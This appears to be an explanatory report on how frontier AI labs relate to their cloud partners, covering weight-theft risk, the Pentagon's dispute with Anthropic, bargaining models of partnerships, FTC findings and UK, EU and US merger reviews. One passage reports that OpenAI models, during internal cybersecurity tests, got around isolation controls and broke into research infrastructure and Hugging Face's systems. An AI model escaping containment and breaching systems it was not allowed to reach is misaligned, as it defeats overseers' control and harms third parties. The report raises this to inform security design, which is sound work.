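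Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both statements. Amazon and Google cannot sell a Claude model that Anthropic has not given them, so the release pause probably holds on their clouds without any special clause. Anthropic did not withdraw any models it had already released, and customers could still buy them everywhere.

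All of these measures work by keeping a model from being finished or from leaving the lab. Neither company is known to have published a term that lets it stop a copy that a partner is already running.

A law could stop a cloud partner from deploying a model, which a lab's internal order cannot do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether a model's developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back". He wants legislation that could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. If such a law covered every company that deploys a model, Amazon or Microsoft would also have to stop deploying it, regardless of their contracts with the lab.

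### More copies, more places to steal from

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. A thief needs only one copy, so each place that stores the weights adds to the risk of theft, even if it is better protected than the lab.

Suppose a lab has a 3 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and two cloud companies with excellent security, which also hold copies, have a 0.5 percent chance each. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen rises from 3 percent to about 4 percent. The cloud companies' security keeps the increase small, but the lab could reduce the total risk only by moving its own copy somewhere safer, for example by relying on a cloud company's security instead of building its own.

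These numbers are invented, and the real risks overlap. If all three sites use the same flawed software, an attacker who finds the flaw could break into all of them, so the extra sites add less to the total risk. Each host also employs engineers who maintain the service and could misuse their access or have their passwords stolen. In 2024, RAND recommended that labs keep their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. Selling a model through several clouds makes that harder.

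Labs have said little in public about what they require of their hosts. Anthropic did address this in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its models. To meet the policy's stricter security standard, it had to document how its models would satisfy the same criteria in a partner's environment. The requirement was sensible, but it was a promise by Anthropic about machines that Amazon and Google manage, and outsiders could not check it. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

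In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require "inference providers" (services that host and run models), as well as developers, to secure the systems they control.

During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab's own systems are therefore not always the safest place for its weights, and its defences have to be designed with the models in mind as well as outside thieves.

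### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's influence

A customer may have the opposite worry, that the lab keeps too much influence over a model the customer depends on. The US government made this argument against Anthropic in 2026.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

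The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

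The worry is reasonable in itself, because an army that plans an operation around software needs to know that the supplier cannot switch it off halfway through. Anthropic's ability to interfere would depend on who ran the model. It could change or stop Claude between requests on a service it operates, but it could not change or stop a fixed copy that a cloud company or the government ran.

A customer that holds a model's weights is protected from a sudden shutdown, but the lab keeps some influence because it chose the model's behaviour in training. If Anthropic has trained a model to refuse to choose targets, a copy on a military network will tend to refuse too, unless the customer can retrain it.

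The appeals ruling makes it harder for a lab to keep control of its models for safety reasons. Keys that expire every few days would let a lab recall a dangerous model from every host, but they would also let it cut off a customer during a political or commercial dispute. A lab that wants government contracts therefore has a reason not to build such a system, or to leave it out of the government's copy.

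A contract can reduce the conflict by listing the faults that justify an immediate shutdown, such as a stolen copy or a model that attacks other systems, and by requiring long notice before a shutdown for any other reason. That would help a hospital or a bank, which mainly wants a reliable service. It would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because the two disagreed about which uses of Claude were acceptable.

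## Does the partner control the lab? A bargaining model and the regulators' findings

A contract about models that nobody has built yet cannot settle every dispute in advance. In 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI had no reason to write a clause about agents that keep track of a task for hours, because no such products existed. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. When an issue arises that the contract does not settle, the two sides have to bargain, and the outcome depends largely on how well each could manage without the other.

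Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed the theory in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. They argued that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. For example, a company that owns a data centre can refuse to let a tenant expand unless the lease entitles the tenant to more space. This power strengthens the owner's position in later negotiations, which gives it more reason to invest beforehand.

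Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole applied the idea to research in 1994. In their model, a research unit and its customer decide which of them will own an invention. Ownership should go to the side whose effort matters more to the result, which is often the research unit. But a research unit with no money cannot pay the customer to give up ownership, so the customer may keep it even though the invention would be worth more if the research unit owned it. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2019, when it needed capital for computing power and had little to offer except rights to its technology.

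### Splitting the value of a partnership

Suppose a lab and its cloud partner can make 100 together in a year, in any unit of money. Without the partner, the lab could make 20 with whatever chips it could rent elsewhere. Without the lab, the partner could make 10 by selling a weaker model of its own. Economists call these fallback amounts outside options. A simple bargaining formula gives each side its outside option plus half of what cooperation adds:

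Lab's share = lab's option + ½ × (joint value − lab's option − partner's option)

Cooperation adds 70 here, so the lab gets 20 plus half of that, or 55, and the partner gets 45. The table shows how the split changes if the partner obtains a licence to run the lab's model, and if the lab then signs with a second cloud company.

| Situation | Lab's option | Partner's option | What cooperation adds | Lab's share | Partner's share |
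|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence, one cloud | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Partner has a licence | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Partner has a licence, lab has a second cloud | 45 | 40 | 15 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

The licence moves 15 from the lab to the partner even though the partnership continues and still makes 100. For this to happen, the partner only needs to be able to run the model alone, and the lab needs to know that it can.

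The second cloud works the same way for the lab, even if the lab never moves any work there. It can still be expensive to arrange, because the lab has to adapt its software to another company's chips before its threat to leave is believable. The partnership also becomes more fragile, because cooperation now adds only 15 and a fairly small quarrel could make both companies better off apart. In the first row, cooperation added 70, so they would have put up with much more to keep it.

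### Why rights to future models matter more

A licence to an existing model loses value as the model ages. If the partner's copy is worth 40 in the first year and 20 in the second, the lab's share rises from 40 to 50. Once the copy is worth no more than the partner's own weaker model, the lab's share returns to 55. If the licence also covers each new model, the lab's share stays at 40 for as long as the licence lasts.

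The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, made a similar point about real licences in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete, so existing intellectual property is unlikely to stay valuable unless a capable team keeps developing the products.

A partner's rights to future models can also discourage a lab from building them. Suppose the lab could spend 30 to train a better model. The model would add 50 to what the two companies make together. It would also add 20 to the lab's outside option, because the lab could sell it through another cloud.

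If the partner's licence covers only existing models, the lab's share rises by 35, which is half the sum of 50 and 20. Training the model costs 30, so the lab gains 5. If the licence also covers the new model, and so adds 20 to the partner's outside option, the lab's share rises by only 25. The lab would then lose 5 by training the model, even though the two companies together would gain 20. The partner could prevent this by agreeing to pay part of the training cost, which is one possible explanation for why cloud companies invest in labs whose future models they want.

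All this assumes that the partner could get the new model during a dispute without suing. A right to future models is therefore worth most to a partner that receives them automatically as the lab develops them.

### Where the model fails

The equal split is an assumption. A lab that will run out of cash in three months will usually accept less than half of what cooperation adds, because it cannot wait, while a cloud company with large profits from other businesses can hold out for years.

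The effect of an outside option also depends on whether a company can use it during the dispute or only by leaving for good, as Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986. In the table's first row the partner gets 45, so if it could get 40 only by ending the partnership, it would gain nothing by threatening to leave. The formula fits a partner that already has a working copy and can keep selling its products during the dispute, but it overstates the power of one that would need a year of engineering before its licence was useful.

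Real partners also have a stake in each other's success. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would bear part of any loss it caused there. A lab also usually deals with several cloud companies at once, and each watches what the others get.

The formula divides money, but a lab's independence depends partly on decisions that have no agreed monetary value. In November 2023 some of OpenAI's directors seemed willing to let the company fail, which makes little sense if the only question is how to divide 100. A lab could negotiate a large share of the revenue and still be unable to remove a dangerous model from its partner's products.

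### Evidence from drug development

Small biotechnology firms have made comparable deals for decades. A large drug company pays for their research and receives rights over the drug, such as the right to run clinical trials or manufacture it. Many of these contracts are public because the firms attached them to securities filings.

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, used such contracts to test Aghion and Tirole's prediction about money. They examined 200 agreements, according to their working paper, *The Control of Strategic Alliances*, and studied three companies in detail. The three were ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs; ALZA, which worked on drug delivery; and Repligen, which was working on treatments for inflammation (Lerner and Merges 1998, *Supplemental Materials*). Across the 200 agreements, biotechnology firms with more money kept more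 of the control rights. It was less clear whether firms also kept more rights when a project was further along.

In 2003 Josh Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai studied 200 alliance agreements from 1980 to 1995, comparing those signed when investors were buying biotechnology shares with those signed when money was scarce. When money was scarce, the larger company was more likely to receive most of the control. Those alliances also did worse, and the two sides were more likely to renegotiate them if financial markets later improved.

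This does not prove that a shortage of money caused the loss of control, because firms with weaker science may have had both less money and less to bargain with. But Elfenbein and Lerner found a broadly similar pattern in another young industry. Their *Ownership and control rights in Internet portal alliances, 1995-1999* treats more than 100 alliances as incomplete contracts and finds that the companies divided ownership and control in ways largely consistent with the theory.

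OpenAI's history fits the biotechnology results well, since it won back much of its freedom from Microsoft once other investors were offering it money. However, one company's history is weak evidence. The comparison is also limited because a drug alliance usually concerns a particular patented drug, and the large company cannot stop the scientists' work within days by switching off machines.

### What the FTC saw inside three partnerships

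In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked for the agreements and the companies' reasons for making them. It also asked how the partnerships affected product releases and oversight of the labs, how the companies expected them to affect competition, and what they had told other governments.

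The study covered only three partnerships, and staff said it was not a formal legal or economic analysis. They also blacked out or anonymised much of the detail, so the findings cannot be combined into a description of any one deal.

Staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's top executives consult with the lab or advise it, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Neither right is a veto, but advance notice can help a partner that has other means of pressure. For example, a cloud company that learns in March that its lab will sign with a competitor in June has three months to make a better offer or become less generous with chips. Staff also noted that one person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. That person was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who left OpenAI's board in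 March 2023.

Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, and some also let it test that technology or sell products based on it. Cloud companies could also see how the labs developed their models and what the newest models required. In some cases, employees of one company worked inside the other, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

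The internal documents suggest that cloud companies wanted this access for different reasons. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on full-scale model development when they had already invested in a lab. In the bargaining model, a company that uses the partnership as a bridge improves its outside option every year, while one that cuts back its own research becomes more dependent on the lab, whatever its licence allows.

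Cloud companies also knew a lot about the labs' finances. One saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and another called its partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. A company with this information can estimate how long the lab could hold out in a dispute. The lab probably knows less about the cloud company, whose accounts combine many businesses.

Before any dispute began, one cloud company had also considered what would happen if its lab could not pay, and had concluded that it could sell the computing capacity to other customers or use it itself. This gave it some protection if the partnership failed.

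Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported publishing most of the study but dissented from its fifth section, in which staff discussed how the partnerships might affect other companies' access to chips and talent, the labs' ability to change suppliers, and the use of sensitive information. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) argued that the FTC should act "circumspectly" because its decisions affect companies' incentives to develop AI in the United States. She called the evidence "snapshots" of a few partnerships and noted that some of the analysis relied on press reports. She also thought the study failed to address whether contracts between these companies might include terms that restrict free speech in AI products.

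Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, joined the statement. The two commissioners dissented from the section on possible consequences, but not from the findings on consultation and intellectual property, which come from the companies' own documents and appear in the fourth section.

### Three levels of control in UK law

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. A controlling interest usually means holding most of the votes. De facto control means being able to determine a company's policy without a majority. Material influence, the lowest level, means being able to affect that policy significantly, for example by vetoing some proposals. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

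A cloud company that can stop its lab from dealing with a particular customer may well have material influence over the lab. If it can choose which customers the lab deals with, it is much closer to de facto control. The CMA can review a deal in which a company acquires any of these levels of influence or moves up from one to another. The companies must also be large enough in the UK, and the CMA normally has to act within four months of the deal being completed or becoming public, whichever is later.

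Regulators usually start with shareholdings. According to the law firm Travers Smith, a stake above 25 percent will probably count as material influence, and one of 10 to 15 percent sometimes can. The CMA worked out how to treat contracts with AI labs in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). Microsoft had invested only €15 million in Mistral, a French lab, which would give it less than 1 percent of the company. The CMA asked instead whether Mistral depended on Microsoft for computing power or access to customers. It said that an exclusive deal that locked a lab in, or terms that restricted how the lab sold its technology, could create such dependency. Mistral had other suppliers and sales channels, so the CMA found no material influence.

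Dependency in this sense is much the same as a poor outside option in the bargaining model. In the model, a lab with slightly worse alternatives gets a slightly worse deal, but dependency has no legal consequence until the partner's influence crosses a threshold.

| Partnership or deal | Decision | Did it count as a merger? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | Mistral did not depend on Microsoft |
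| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes, but the CMA cleared it | Microsoft acquired the team and its know-how; Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No | The companies were too small in the relevant UK markets |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | Microsoft's influence had not risen to de facto control |

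### Microsoft and OpenAI: a high degree of influence

The CMA began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 because Microsoft had helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive the month before. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. By 2023 it was too late to review how Microsoft had gained that influence, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

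The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but could not determine it.

**Investment and governance.** Microsoft's formal rights were mostly the ordinary protections of a large investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to OpenAI's non-profit board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. The CMA nevertheless found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence. OpenAI had also complained that Microsoft was using a right over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA blacked out the details but said that the way Microsoft may have used this right was consistent with a high degree of influence.

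The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events of November 2023. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff applied much of the pressure. Microsoft's part in choosing the new board was not decisive either. Testimony and messages made public in 2026 show more consultation than the CMA's published decision does, but do not clearly contradict it.

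OpenAI's exclusive supply deal for computing power had given Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. The deal had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. Microsoft loosened it in January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could still use computing power to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI, though less than before.

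**Intellectual property.** In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with another company, whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its own product with OpenAI's ordinary API. It is unclear from the published decision whether Microsoft refused. Other events suggest that OpenAI could act independently. It made a deal with Apple, added a connection to Google Drive and launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia.

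OpenAI changed its account of Microsoft's influence during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it sent a new submission about Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs", with examples of how Microsoft had used its power. By then OpenAI was planning to restructure and wanted better terms from Microsoft, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. It had an equally good reason to play down that dependence in 2023, when both companies had an interest in ending the investigation quickly.

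The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), records that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. According to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, the campaign group Foxglove saw the outcome as a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the government to weaken the regulator. The speed of the formal stage is poor evidence for that, because officials had already been collecting documents for 15 months. The timing of the changes to the partnership matters more, because the CMA placed particular weight on OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing power and might have reached the opposite decision earlier.

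### Anthropic's partners

In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon denied. It did not have to, because the case met neither size test. Anthropic's UK revenue was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied 25 percent or more.

In its decision, the CMA disclosed some of Amazon's rights in 2024, which went beyond selling Claude to cloud customers. Amazon could consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues. It also had a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services. Amazon said this would let its engineers build products with Claude through Bedrock. The CMA did not mention any right to alter the weights, learn Anthropic's research methods or keep a copy after the agreement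 ended. On the public evidence, this licence is much narrower than Microsoft's licence from OpenAI.

A separate summary of the decision, also titled *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, lists a further right that the CMA blacked out in the later full text. If anyone offered to take control of Anthropic, Amazon would hear first and have time to make a counteroffer. A right like this can deter buyers, who may not want to spend months negotiating only for Amazon to outbid them. It is unclear whether the right survived Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public in 2026, but a takeover would now need the founders' consent either way.

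The CMA did reach a view on influence in the Google case. Its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Google had no votes and no right to appoint a director. A side letter, first signed in October 2022, gave Google consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic than Google did. The CMA read many internal documents and found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google. Most contact between the two companies was about technical matters.

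Anthropic also seemed to have arranged its chip supply, sales channels and funding to avoid depending on one company. None of its agreements with Google required it to get Google's consent to a course of action. The bargaining model would predict this contrast with OpenAI, which at the time had an exclusive cloud supplier.

Both decisions are now two years old, and the deals have grown enormously since. Anthropic would also no longer count as too small. Parliament raised the revenue threshold to £100 million in 2025, but at its earnings rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would exceed that if UK customers provided just over about 0.2 percent of its sales. The CMA would still need to find that a partner's influence had recently reached a level that counts, or risen from one such level to a higher one.

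### When hiring a team counts as a merger

Microsoft argued that its deal with Inflection was not a merger. It said that individual employees had chosen to resign and accept job offers, and that Inflection still owned its products. It also said the licence merely let the new recruits use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

The CMA disagreed. UK law distinguishes between buying a business and buying "bare assets", such as equipment, that anyone could get on the open market. Microsoft had hired almost the whole team together, along with its shared know-how, and the team could keep developing consumer AI products much as before. The CMA considered that enough to count as acquiring a business even without the licence, and the licence strengthened its conclusion.

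This time the deal was large enough for the CMA to review. Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, so the CMA could count ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's activities. Microsoft's chatbots, including ChatGPT, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, together had more than 25 percent of UK visits to chatbot websites, though Pi contributed only between 0 and 5 percentage points. The CMA cleared the deal because Pi had struggled to attract and keep users and its competitors saw it as little threat.

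On this reasoning, Microsoft would almost certainly have faced a merger review if it had hired most of OpenAI's staff in November 2023. Clearance would have been much harder to get because OpenAI made the leading chatbot. But the review would probably have come after the staff had moved, and even if a regulator ordered Microsoft to undo the deal, it could not order several hundred people to return to their old jobs.

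### Action in the EU and the United States

EU merger law has a higher threshold than UK law. It applies only when one company gains lasting control, meaning "decisive influence", over another. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained such control over OpenAI. She added that the European Commission would ask about the exclusivity terms in their agreement, which EU competition law can cover even without a merger.

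The Commission agreed with the CMA that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was in substance a merger, but it dropped the case in September 2024 for a procedural reason. Inflection was too small for an automatic EU review, and the EU's highest court had just ruled that the Commission could not accept cases from member states that had no power to review them themselves.

In the United States, the most direct threat to one of these partnerships came from the Justice Department's antitrust case over Google's search business. After a court ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search, the department proposed in November 2024 that Google should have to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department withdrew the proposal and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future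 AI investments. Because the case was about search, the court did not have to decide how much influence Google had over Anthropic.

### Why "no merger" does not mean "independent"

Joel Bamford, who signed the OpenAI decision for the CMA, warned that it covered only jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The decision includes the same warning. It leaves open whether the partnership harms competition. Whether OpenAI is independent is a separate question from both jurisdiction and harm to competition.

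Merger law covers changes in control. If a lab depended as heavily on its partner in 2025 as it did in 2019, there is no new merger to review. The law also excludes many deals that are small in a particular country, but Anthropic's low UK revenue in 2024 did not affect how much Amazon could influence its decisions.

The CMA's definition of "policy" also covers a lab's strategy and commercial goals but includes little about safety decisions. The CMA could therefore find that a partner does not control a lab even if the partner can keep using a model that the lab wants to withdraw.

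A partner with material influence over a lab's sales cannot necessarily dictate what the lab researches or when it stops a training run. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products, and the CMA's published decision does not contradict this.

A supplier can also gain power over a lab without any change that merger law would recognise. To treat SpaceX's right to withdraw computing power from Anthropic as material influence, the CMA would have to show that Anthropic depended on SpaceX enough for SpaceX to affect Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic could respond by listing its other suppliers. If SpaceX then gave notice, it would be ending its influence rather than acquiring any, so a merger regulator would have nothing to review.
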